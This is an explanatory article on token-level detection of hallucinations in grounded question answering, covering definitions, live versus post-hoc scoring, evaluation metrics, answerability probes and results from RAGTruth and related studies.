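# Detecting hallucinated tokens while a model answers a question from a given passage

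## Grounded answers, tokens and what counts as a hallucination

Grounded question answering is the task of answering a question from a given passage, using only what the passage supports. The answer usually comes from a large language model, a neural network that continues text. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step first finds suitable passages in a collection, such as a company's manuals or court rulings, and places them in the model's prompt with the question. The passages can contain private or recent material that the model's training data lacked, and a reader can check the answer against them.

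Answers need to be checked against the passage because models alter details and add new ones, sometimes even when the passage answers the question in full. Researchers call such unsupported text a hallucination. Many detectors give a single result for the whole answer. Token-level detectors score each token, a small unit of text, and some can do so while the model is still generating the answer.

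In an invented example, the passage reads, "The Aldern Bridge opened in 1932. It was designed by Mira Holt." A user asks who designed the bridge and when it opened. The model answers, "It was designed by Mira Holt and opened in 1934, after six years of work." The model got the designer right and the year wrong, and nothing in the passage supports the six years of work.

### How a model writes an answer

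Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, but the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers comes to 27 tokens. A tokenizer may also split a year such as "1934" into "19" and "34".

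The question, the passage and whatever the model has written so far (the prefix) enter the network as one sequence of tokens. The network, in most current models a transformer, replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds one vector to the token's current vector, and then a small feed-forward network adds another (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023, *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*). Attention computes a set of weights over the token's own position and all earlier ones, and mixes in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The feed-forward network works on each position alone, so "1932" in the passage can affect the position where the model is about to write a year only through attention. The vector a layer produces for a token is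 the token's hidden state at that layer.

From the last layer's hidden state at the latest position, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits u into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(u_w) / Σ_v exp(u_v)

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which are usually computed after dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. The model adds the chosen token to the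 prefix and repeats the computation until it produces a token that marks the end.

Information in such a model flows only from left to right, so the hidden state of the fifth answer token depends only on the prompt and the first five answer tokens. Ordinary decoding also never revises tokens it has already generated. Once the wrong date, "1934", is in the prefix, the model continues from that date as it would from any other text, and it generates "after six years of work" conditioned on the error.

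### Support and truth

Much of the current vocabulary comes from research on summarisation. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) count a summary as hallucinated if it has a span, meaning an unbroken run of words, that the input document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document do not count. By this standard, "Holt was the bridge's designer" and "it opened in the early 1930s" are fine answers to parts of the bridge question, though neither copies the passage.

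Truth is not part of the definition. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates faithfulness, which is consistency with the source, from factuality, which is consistency with the world. An answer can have either one without the other. In an example from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and a user asks where, according to the document, the games took place. The answer "Paris" would be a hallucination even though it is true, and "Mars" would be supported even though it is false. Likewise, if the Aldern Bridge had really opened in 1934 and the passage contained a misprint, "1934" would still be a hallucination, and it would be correct for a detector to flag it.

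This standard can seem unreasonable, and Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept unsupported text in summaries when it was factual and made the summary better. Their data suggest that such cases were rare. Trained annotators marked hallucinated spans in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, and over 90% of the additions that went beyond the article were wrong. The summaries came from 2020 models, though, and the models with the most pretraining had the highest share of correct additions, so the figure may be quite different for a 2026 model. The better argument for the strict standard in question answering is practical, because judging support requires only the passage, while judging truth requires an outside authority on every subject users ask about.

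What counts as a hallucination depends on which standard is chosen. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) ask for that choice to be made explicit by specifying a reference that determines what is true and a policy for conflicts between sources. Suppose the passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where Holmes lives answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call the answer a hallucination, while a researcher who works on general-knowledge questions might not. In grounded question answering, the passage is the reference and takes precedence over any source that conflicts with it.

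The choice also separates similar lines of research. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained detectors that flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them, but their labels came from web searches rather than a given passage. If the passage misprinted the bridge's opening year, an answer that repeated the error would count as a hallucination under web-based labels but not under passage-based ones.

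### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations

In the most common usage, which CH-Wang and colleagues follow, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the passage, and an extrinsic one is neither supported nor contradicted by it. "1934" is intrinsic, because the passage gives 1932. "After six years of work" is extrinsic, because the work may well have taken six years but nobody could tell from the passage. In an example from CH-Wang and colleagues, a text mentions a Nubian goat and its summary adds that the Nubian goat is a British breed. The added claim is extrinsic, though true.

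Papers define these terms in incompatible ways, so their results need to be read with their definitions in mind. Maynez and colleagues classify errors by where the material came from. Intrinsic errors misuse terms that are in the document, and extrinsic errors bring in terms that are not. By this definition, "1934" is arguably extrinsic because it does not appear in the passage. Bang and colleagues define extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data, and intrinsic hallucination as anything that the input contradicts or fails to support. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) adopts this scheme, under which both errors in the bridge answer are intrinsic. Liu and colleagues count only claims that are false according to the reference. They label a claim "unknown" if the reference leaves it open,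 so the six years of work might not count as a hallucination.

Liu's rule seems too lenient for a reader who asked for an answer from the passage, because an invented construction period looks as authoritative as a wrong date. The contradiction-based pair of terms is more useful here, with both kinds counted as hallucination.

### From whole answers to single tokens

A detector can judge an answer at several levels of detail. An answer-level detector gives one verdict or score for the entire answer. Agnimo and colleagues, for instance, treat an answer as bad if it contains at least one hallucinated span. Under this rule, the bridge answer is bad, but the user doesn't learn which part to distrust.

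Sentence-level detection helps locate an error in a long answer, but the bridge answer is a single sentence, so the correct "Mira Holt" gets the same label as the wrong year. A detector that needs complete sentences also has to wait for each sentence to end. Obeso and colleagues point out that splitting the text into separate factual claims and checking each one has the same drawback. The rewritten claims also no longer line up with the original tokens.

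Span-level detection returns the hallucinated stretches of the answer. *SOPO* (2026), which covers question answering and summarisation with retrieved documents, defines the output as a set of start and end positions in the answer, which is empty if the answer has no hallucinations. For the bridge answer, the correct output is two spans, "1934" and "after six years of work". Token-level detection gives every token its own score. These scores are easy to convert into spans. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) flags each token whose score exceeds a threshold and joins neighbouring flagged tokens.

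The finer levels are useful because hallucinations tend to be short, and a verdict on the whole output doesn't show the reader where they are. RAGTruth is a widely used corpus of model-written answers, summaries and descriptions of data in which people marked the unsupported spans. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) counts 13,277 such spans in its 17,790 outputs. The median span is 5 tokens long, while the outputs average about 130 tokens. In *CORTEX*, Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) start from the same observation about long RAG answers.

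### Live and post-hoc detection

A live detector scores token i with no access to later text:

s_i = f(question, passage, tokens 1 to i)

A post-hoc detector has the finished answer to work with:

s_i = f(question, passage, whole answer)

A post-hoc score can support highlighting in a finished answer, a rewrite of the bad parts, or an audit of stored conversations. Only a live score makes it possible to stop a bad token before the user reads it or the model builds on it. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) lists real-time filtering and targeted correction among the reasons for working at token level. Speed matters for these uses because, as Itkin (2026) notes in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, if an alarm comes ten tokens late, a false claim has already reached the reader of streamed text. In the bridge answer, fewer than ten tokens follow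 "1934", so the answer would end before such an alarm.

A detector is live if it scores each token using only information available by the time the model has written that token, even if an experimenter runs it later. CH-Wang and colleagues score each token from the prompt and the answer up to that token, so their method is live in this sense. Hidden states in a left-to-right model depend only on earlier text, so feeding the finished answer back through the same model, a procedure called forced decoding, recovers the states it had while writing. Agnimo and colleagues recover token probabilities for RAGTruth answers in the same way. A test on finished answers can therefore be a fair test of live detection, provided that no later token enters the score. Encoder models compute each token's vector from the words on both sides of it, so they fail this condition if they receive the complete answer.

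The probability of "1934" is available when the decoding rule picks the token, but its hidden state is available only one step later, after the network has processed the token as input. A system that filters on hidden states therefore has to delay outputting each token by one step.

Live detection is harder because some of the evidence appears only in later words. When the model writes "after", the sentence could still continue "after Mira Holt designed it", which the passage arguably supports. "After" becomes the start of a hallucination only once the next words are written, but an annotator who marks the finished answer will label it as hallucinated. The same happens within a word. Obeso and colleagues give the example of "born in 2002", where perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. By the same logic, the "19" in "1934" is still correct.

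*DRIFT* (2026) gives a rough indication of how much the later text helps, though on a different task, multiple-choice questions with no passage. Its answer-level detector, trained on complete answers, scored 4.9 points higher in AUROC (a measure of ranking quality, defined below) when given the whole answer than when given only the first 5%. The gain is modest, but judging a whole answer may depend less on exact wording than judging a single token does.

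### Measuring a detector

The bridge answer illustrates the standard measures. If we treat each of its 15 words as one token and ignore punctuation, six tokens are hallucinated: "1934" and the five words of "after six years of work". Suppose a detector flags "in", "1934", "six" and "years".

Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, here 3 of 4, or 0.75. Recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags, here 3 of 6, or 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high. Here it is 0.6.

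These three depend on the score threshold for flagging a token, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated token gets a higher score than a randomly chosen supported one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Average precision (AP) is precision averaged over all levels of recall as the threshold falls. Guessing gives an AP roughly equal to the share of tokens that are hallucinated.

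The share of hallucinated tokens is 0.4 in the bridge answer but much lower in real outputs. The RAGTruth counts above, with a mean span length of 9.4 tokens, give a share of roughly 5%. At that rate, a detector can rank tokens well and still raise mostly false alarms. For example, a detector that catches 80% of hallucinated tokens and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones would, in 1,000 tokens, flag 40 of the 50 hallucinated tokens and 95 of the 950 supported ones, for a precision of about 0.3. Such a detector could have an AUROC of 0.9, so a token-level AUROC means little without the AP or the precision.

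## Why a passage that answers the question does not prevent hallucination

Models hallucinate even on answerable questions, whose answers a reader could derive from the passage. They also often answer questions that the passage cannot answer, and researchers have built good detectors for that situation. A system can compare the question with the passage once, before the answer begins, and decline when the information is missing. That check cannot catch hallucinations on answerable questions, so scoring every token is still useful.

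### Detecting unanswerable questions

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) investigated whether models that invent an answer when the passage has none still encode in their hidden states that the question is unanswerable. They tested three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters (Flan-T5-xxl, Flan-UL2 and OPT-IML) on three question-answering datasets. SQuAD 2.0 includes unanswerable questions that people wrote about a given paragraph. Natural Questions consists of real Google queries, and Slobodkin and colleagues created its unanswerable cases by pairing each query with a closely related paragraph that did not contain the answer. MuSiQue questions require several facts, and in the unanswerable versions the passages lack at least one of them.

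The first test changed only the prompt. When the prompt just asked for an answer, the models seldom declined, and their F1 at recognising unanswerable questions ranged from 5.7 to 46.3 out of 100. Slobodkin and colleagues then added a hint, such as an instruction to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer. On Natural Questions, this raised the F1 of Flan-T5-xxl from 5.7 to 85.6. The hint also lowered exact-match accuracy on answerable questions by 7.1% on average.

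The second test examined candidate answers that the models generated but did not output. Beam search is a decoding rule that keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step and outputs the highest-scoring one at the end. As the researchers widened the beam from one candidate to seven, a reply such as "unanswerable" appeared more often among the final candidates, but the top candidate was still usually an invented answer.

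For the third test, they trained a linear classifier for each model and dataset on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions. Its input was the last-layer hidden state at the first step of the answer, before the model had generated any answer text. With the plain prompt, the classifiers reached an F1 between 75.5 and 90.4. The same kind of classifier reached at most 48.4 on the initial embedding layer, where the network has not yet mixed in any context. Classifiers trained on one dataset also worked on the others, though less well.

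A classifier can pick up information that the model never uses, so Slobodkin and colleagues also tried erasing the information about answerability. They modified Flan-UL2's first-step state with a projection that removes whatever a linear classifier could use to predict answerability and otherwise changes the state as little as possible. On SQuAD 2.0, with a beam of three, the model's F1 at recognising unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2. Exact-match accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the erasure somewhat affected ordinary answering too.

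The way the datasets were built may have made the classifiers' task easier. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) tested how well answerability can be predicted without comparing the question with the passage. On SQuAD 2.0, a classifier that saw only the questions ranked the answerable one higher in 61% of pairs. On MuSiQue, a classifier that saw only the passages picked the right set in 76% of pairs. Slobodkin and colleagues assembled their MuSiQue test differently, so these figures don't apply to it directly. They are still a reason to treat the highest probe scores with some caution, though the erasure result is harder to attribute to how the datasets were built.

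For grounded answers, though, the scoring is a bigger limitation. Slobodkin and colleagues counted any attempt to answer as a prediction that the question was answerable, whether or not the answer was correct. Under this rule, a model that dates the Aldern Bridge to 1934 succeeds. Their appendix gives accuracy on answerable questions alone. With the plain prompt, exact match was 88 to 89% on SQuAD 2.0, but only 53 to 66% on Natural Questions and 56 to 66% on MuSiQue. Exact match penalises harmless differences in wording, so the true error rates were lower than these figures suggest. But the models still scored only 68 to 78 out of 100 on MuSiQue under a measure that gives credit for overlapping words.

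### A score fixed before the answer begins

CH-Wang and colleagues objected briefly in their related-work section that hallucination "could happen even in theoretically answerable questions". They were contrasting the answerability classifier with their own detectors, which mark hallucinated spans as a model generates text. They did not test the objection on question answering, since their data came from summarisation, dialogue and restaurant descriptions. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) starts from the same observation about retrieved passages. Part of the objection needs no experiment, because it follows from what an answerability check takes as input.

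Let g(question, passage) be any score that a system computes before the model starts its answer. Suppose the model then samples n different answers from the same prompt. Each of them gets the same score:

score(answer 1) = score(answer 2) = … = score(answer n) = g(question, passage)

If some of these answers contain hallucinations and others do not, both kinds get the same score. AUROC compares each bad answer with each good one and counts a tie as half a success, so within this prompt it is exactly 0.5, however accurately g predicts answerability. Even a perfect g would classify the bridge question as answerable whether the model then wrote 1932 or 1934.

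The same reasoning applies to tokens. In the bridge answer, "Mira Holt", "1934" and "six years" would all get the same score, so the score cannot locate the error. A system that always decodes greedily produces only one answer per prompt, so there are no answers to compare, but the score still cannot locate an error within that answer. The argument also applies to the classifier of Slobodkin and colleagues, because the hidden state it takes as input depends only on the prompt.

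A score of this kind can look better than it is because it can still predict which prompts are risky. For example, suppose a detector scores ten sampled answers to each of two prompts. Eight answers to the first prompt contain a hallucination, as do two answers to the second. The detector gives every answer to the first prompt a score of 1 and every answer to the second a score of 0. Pooling the 20 answers gives 100 pairs of a bad answer and a good one. The detector ranks 64 pairs correctly, ties on 32 and gets 4 wrong, for an AUROC of 0.80, but its AUROC within each prompt is only 0.5. Chen and colleagues give this risk as their reason for comparing only cases built from the same underlying example.

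Forecasts of this sort have worked, at least for questions without a passage. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) trained detectors on the hidden states of three Qwen3 models for general-knowledge, mathematical and medical questions. They computed one version of the score before the answer began. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, it distinguished wrong answers from correct ones better than an ordinary linear probe that could use the finished answer. The two detectors also differed in design, so timing alone may not explain this result. The early score may work partly because a model's state after reading a question can reflect how hard the question is. It should not be expected to show which of several sampled answers to the same question are correct.

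Common test sets make this weakness hard to see. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) points out that RAGTruth contains only one answer per model and prompt. An annotated hallucination might be rare for that prompt, with most other sampled answers free of hallucinations. A whole-answer test on such data therefore provides little evidence of whether a detector can separate good and bad answers by the same model to the same question.

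### Wrong answers from sufficient passages

Measuring how often models go wrong on answerable questions requires a test for answerability. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides one by defining a context as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. The definition does not refer to a known correct answer, so a passage with a misprint can still be sufficient. This fits the standard of support used for grounded answers.

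The reader may combine facts in the context but may not assume missing ones. If the context contains only "Bob's mother was born in New York", it is insufficient for answering where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient with the added facts that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Similarly, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to determine which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

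Joren and colleagues had people apply this definition to 115 deliberately difficult questions from standard benchmarks. The labellers judged the context sufficient in 63 cases and insufficient in 52. Five models then answered the questions, and the researchers classed each response as correct, an abstention or a hallucination, by which they mean a wrong answer. They report percentages, which convert to these counts:

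| Model | Wrong answers, sufficient context (of 63) | Wrong answers, insufficient context (of 52) | Share of wrong answers that had sufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 | 21 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 19 | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11 | 10 | 52% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 16 | 18 | 47% |

Every model gave some wrong answers even when people had judged the passage sufficient, with rates ranging from 3.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 25.4% for Gemma 2 27B. Claude's rate was low partly because it abstained on 11% of these questions. The samples are small, so differences of a few answers between models mean little.

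To label more questions, Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example. Its labels matched the human ones in 93% of the 115 cases. They then used it to label 452 questions from FreshQA, which asks about facts that change over time, and 500 each from MuSiQue and HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. When the context was sufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o each answered 89.1% of FreshQA questions and 83.4% of MuSiQue questions correctly. On HotpotQA, they answered 67.5% and 71.9% correctly, respectively. Gemma 2 27B answered only 27.5% correctly on FreshQA and 23.3% on MuSiQue. The remaining responses include abstentions, but in most cases wrong answers outnumbered them. Joren and colleagues concluded that "open-book QA cannot be solved by improving retrieval alone."

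These figures only approximate the hallucination rates that matter for token-level detection. They come from comparing each answer with a reference answer from the dataset, which sometimes disagreed with the supplied source, so a model that followed the source would count as wrong. The automatic labels also contain errors, so some of the "sufficient" contexts in the larger sets were probably insufficient. An answer that names the right designer but invents a six-year construction period would count as correct. The first two problems exaggerate the rate and the third understates it, and there is no good way to tell from the published numbers which effect is larger.

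A separate experiment suggests that hallucinations on answerable questions also pose a different detection problem. Ridder and Schilling (2024), in *The HalluRAG Dataset*, collected facts added to Wikipedia after 22 February 2024, too late to be in their models' training data. GPT-4o wrote a question about each fact, and each question appeared once with the passage that answered it and once with an unrelated passage. Ridder and Schilling then trained small neural networks to detect hallucinated sentences from a model's hidden states, using data balanced so that guessing would score 50%.

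Ridder and Schilling trained and tested networks separately on answerable and unanswerable questions. The networks for Mistral-7B reached nearly 100% accuracy on unanswerable questions and about 70% on answerable ones, while those for Llama-2-7B reached 82 to 87% and 75 to 78%. Ridder and Schilling attribute the gap to the difficulty of telling correct statements from incorrect ones when a question is answerable, whereas for an unanswerable question the network mainly has to detect whether the response amounts to "I don't know".

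A test that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions can hide this difference. One Llama-2-7B detector, trained on both kinds of question, scored 65.4% on the full test set. It scored almost the same, 64.6%, when trained only on unanswerable questions, and 48.4% when trained only on answerable ones. Networks that used the same hidden states scored about 83% when trained and tested only on unanswerable questions. If the detector trained only on unanswerable questions also scored about 83% on the unanswerable half of the full test, it was close to guessing on the answerable half.

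### How often grounded answers contain hallucinations

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains the largest set of human judgements on grounded question answering. Six models answered 989 everyday questions from MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of search queries, using three retrieved passages per question. Annotators found at least one hallucinated span in 29.1% of the 5,934 answers. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) later tested newer models on 139 of the RAGTruth questions. A language model judged the answers, with human-annotated answers by other models for comparison.

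| Model | Judge | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | People | 510 of 989 (51.6%) |
| Llama-2-13B | People | 399 of 989 (40.3%) |
| Mistral-7B | People | 378 of 989 (38.2%) |
| Llama-2-70B | People | 320 of 989 (32.4%) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | People | 75 of 989 (7.6%) |
| GPT-4 | People | 48 of 989 (4.9%) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Language model | 8 of 139 (5.8%) |
| GPT-4o | Language model | 7 of 139 (5.0%) |
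| GPT-4.5-preview | Language model | 7 of 139 (5.0%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Language model | 13 of 139 (9.4%) |

The first six rows illustrate the argument about fixed scores. All six models answered the same questions from the same passages, so a checker that reads only the question and passage would give all six answers to a question the same score. Yet Llama-2-7B hallucinated about ten times as often as GPT-4. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports nearly the same spread, from 4.4% to 51.2%, on a slightly smaller selection of the answers.

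RAGTruth does not label whether each question is answerable from its passages, so its labels don't give a hallucination rate for answerable questions alone. The prompt told the models to reply "Unable to answer based on given passages" if the information was missing, and some of the 29.1% surely come from models that ignored this instruction. Joren and colleagues' 63 human-labelled questions give a more direct figure for answerable questions, but the sample is much smaller and was deliberately made harder.

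The newer rows suggest that progress on this test had slowed by 2025. GPT-4.5-preview did about as well as GPT-3.5-turbo, a model two years older. But with 139 questions, a count of 7 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2.5% to 10%, so a halving of the rate could easily go undetected, and the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the others could be chance.

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) tests models on documents about a simulated world, so they cannot know the facts from training. Its faithfulness measure combines questions that the documents answer with questions about entities that do not exist. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the open-weight model GLM-4.5 scored 94.7% and invented nothing about the non-existent entities. All its errors were therefore on questions that the documents did answer, at a rate of at least 5.3%, though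 some of these errors may be omissions rather than hallucinations. Some models did worse with longer inputs. GLM-4.6 fabricated answers about non-existent entities in 10.2% of cases with shorter inputs and 78.6% with longer ones.

None of these counts includes a frontier model from late 2026. The strongest current models may well do better on short passages and simple questions, so 5% should not be quoted as their rate. But the rate fell so little between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.5-preview that we can't assume it is now zero.

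Any hallucination rate per answer also depends on how much the model writes. Niu and colleagues divided the answers into three groups by length and found more hallucinated spans in longer answers. Two systems with the same rate per token could therefore have quite different rates per answer if one writes longer answers. Passage length made no difference in question answering, with about 0.5 hallucinated spans per answer in all three passage-length groups.

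### How the errors arise

In some cases the model picks the wrong detail from the passage. In an example from Niu and colleagues, a user asks how to prepare for an ultrasound. The passage says that 3D ultrasounds give good pictures between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and that the best pictures are between 24 and 30 weeks. The model recommended "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". Both numbers and the phrase "the best pictures" are in the passage, but the model attached the phrase to the wrong range. A detector that only checked whether "20" and "32" appear in the passage would miss this error, though it would catch "1934" in the bridge answer.

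Other questions require the model to combine facts. Joren and colleagues give the example of a question about when the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The context says that the British Railways Board published the booklet in 1991, operated from 1963 to 2001, and ran most British railway services until 1997. To answer "2001", a model has to identify the publisher and then choose among several years, including 1997, which would look plausible. When Joren and colleagues examined wrong answers that models gave despite sufficient context, they attributed some to failures to combine facts or do arithmetic, but could not explain a substantial number of the errors.

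Slobodkin and colleagues also found that models did worse on questions that need several paragraphs. Their three models scored 93 to 95 out of 100 for word overlap on answerable single-paragraph questions from SQuAD 2.0, and 68 to 78 on answerable multi-paragraph questions from MuSiQue. The datasets differ in other ways too, including how much similar data the models were trained on, so the difficulty of combining facts probably explains only part of the gap.

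A third source of error is the model's memory of its training data. Suppose a country raises a tax from 20% to 22%, and a passage from the new tax guide gives the new rate. A model trained on many copies of the old guide may still write "20%", even though the passage clearly answers the question, because that training strongly raises the probability of the old figure. CH-Wang and colleagues list such conflicts between prompt and memory among the known contributors to hallucination.

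A model given a passage still draws on its memory, meaning what it learned in training. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered correctly in 35 to 62% of cases where the passage lacked enough information. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, such as those to yes-or-no questions, but the researchers attribute most of them to memory. Relying on memory is useful when the passage lacks the answer and the aim is a true answer, but it produces a hallucination when the memory conflicts with the passage. Later work has tried to measure, inside the network, how much memory and the passage each influence each token.

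But memory cannot be the whole explanation. Ridder and Schilling chose facts that their models could not have seen in training, and the models still produced enough hallucinations on answerable questions to train and test separate detectors. Across both answerable and unanswerable questions, about 21% of Llama-2-7B's sentences and 10% of Mistral-7B's were hallucinated.

The wording of the instructions also made a large difference in that experiment, in which Ridder and Schilling assigned one of three prompt templates at random. With a short, widely used template, Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 31 to 41% of sentences, depending on the model's numerical precision. This fell to 17 to 18% with a template that described the model's knowledge as limited to the supplied text. These figures again include unanswerable questions, so some of the improvement probably came from the model declining to answer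 more often.

The most common problem in question answering seems to be added detail. Niu and colleagues found far more spans that added information absent from the passages than spans that contradicted them, especially in question answering. The addition can be a single word. In one of their examples, a recipe says to stir in onions, and the model writes "cooked onions". This is a reasonable guess, but a reader following the answer would cook the onions first, a step that isn't in the recipe.

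Added detail shows most clearly why an answerable question does little to prevent hallucination. The passage may fully answer the question, but the model can go on to write a sentence that answers something else. In the bridge example, the model answered the question and then added how long the construction took, which the user had not asked and the passage does not cover. In RAGTruth, hallucinations in question answering cluster towards the end of the answer. This would be expected if models tend to answer first and elaborate afterwards, although early errors could also be leading to later ones.

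Some of these additions are probably true. The RAGTruth annotators marked spans that might be correct even though the passages did not mention them. In the question-answering part, they marked 846 of the 2,927 hallucinated spans, or 29%. Niu and colleagues still count these as hallucinations because models often get such details wrong and their knowledge may be out of date. The high share suggests that models draw much of the added material from memory, in which case the third and fourth kinds of error overlap. It also means that a detector of false statements would miss many unsupported spans.

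### What answerability checks are good for

Models still answer many questions they should decline. Chen and colleagues told 12 open-weight models, ranging from 135 million to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. Each model received 300 cases with sufficient evidence and 300 without. Across the models, between 40.0% and 99.3% of the cases without sufficient evidence got an answer, and up to 29.7% of the cases with sufficient evidence got a refusal.

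More cautious models were not reliably better at judging when to answer. Qwen3-14B answered only 40.7% of the insufficient cases, among the best results, but it also refused 27.0% of the sufficient ones. SmolLM2-135M, the smallest model, answered nearly everything. None of the 12 models is a frontier model. Like the experiments of Slobodkin and colleagues, the test records whether a model answered but not whether the answer was right.

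A separate check before generation can help when the passages are insufficient. The system can then search again, look in a different collection or tell the user that it has no answer, without generating a response that it would have to discard. Chen and colleagues built a checker for this purpose, called RINSE, which adds up three signals. The first is whether the passages cover every part of the question, and the second is whether they contain a stretch of text that could serve as an answer. For the third, a small language model reads all the passages together and judges whether they are sufficient.

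Across six datasets, RINSE ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence in 83.7% of matched pairs, compared with 74.6% for the best of ten earlier methods and 78.4% for a frontier model queried directly. RINSE takes 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor, while the 12 models took between 92 and 855 milliseconds to write a short answer. On its weakest dataset, RINSE ranked only 68.4% of pairs correctly, so it cannot reliably screen out insufficient evidence everywhere.

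A model can give an unfaithful answer even when the passage contains all the evidence it needs. It is also hard to tell from a fluent answer whether the evidence was complete. Chen and colleagues used NeoQA, a dataset of fabricated news that models cannot know from training. Four methods that use a generated answer ranked the sufficient passages higher in only 50 to 52% of pairs, barely better than guessing, while RINSE reached 77.3%.

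Joren and colleagues trained a simple model to predict wrong answers from two inputs: a label for whether the passage was sufficient to answer the question, and the answering model's own estimate of its confidence. The system declined to answer when the predicted risk was too high. Among the questions it did answer, the share of correct answers rose by 2 to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. The benefit was uneven, and for Gemma 2 27B on MuSiQue, the fitted model gave the sufficiency label no weight.

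On Joren and colleagues' 115 human-labelled questions, the five models gave 122 wrong answers in total. A perfect answerability check, which declined exactly the questions with insufficient context, would have avoided 76 of them. It would also have withheld 31 correct answers, which is why Joren and colleagues call blanket refusal heavy-handed. That objection is weaker in strictly grounded question answering, where unsupported answers are unwanted even when they are correct. The other 46 wrong answers came from sufficient passages, so the check would not have prevented them.

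## How tokens are labelled and detectors are scored

Catching the remaining 46 wrong answers requires a detector that scores the answer itself. To train or test one, researchers need answers whose hallucinated tokens are already known. They usually have a person or a language model mark each unsupported stretch of a finished answer. A program then labels a token 1 if it overlaps a marked stretch and 0 otherwise.

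Annotators mark hallucinations by their position in the text, so the token labels depend on how a model's tokenizer splits that text. If an annotator marks "1934", that counts as one hallucinated token or two, depending on the model. Published figures for the same data can therefore differ. By one count, the median hallucinated span in RAGTruth is 5 tokens long, while *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* reports a median of 6 to 8, depending on the model.

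### RAGTruth

To build RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues gave 2,965 prompts to six models and collected one answer from each.

| Task | Answers | Answers with a hallucination | Hallucinated spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 5,934 | 29.1% | 2,927 |
| Describing a business from structured data | 6,198 | 68.6% | 9,290 |
| Summarising news | 5,658 | 29.8% | 2,072 |

Only a fifth of the spans come from question answering, while almost two thirds come from descriptions of restaurants and nightlife venues. A detector's score on the whole corpus may therefore be a poor measure of how well it works on answers to questions.

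The annotators had degrees in English, communications or a related field. They saw the source text and all six answers on one page, and two of them marked each answer independently. They sorted the spans into four types:

- An evident conflict directly contradicts the source, as "1934" does in the bridge answer.
- A subtle conflict shifts the meaning, for example by swapping in a word with different implications. "Mira Holt built the bridge" might count, since the passage says only that Holt designed it.
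- Evident baseless information is an invented detail, such as the six years of work.
- Subtle baseless information is an inferred detail or sentiment, such as calling the bridge "much loved".

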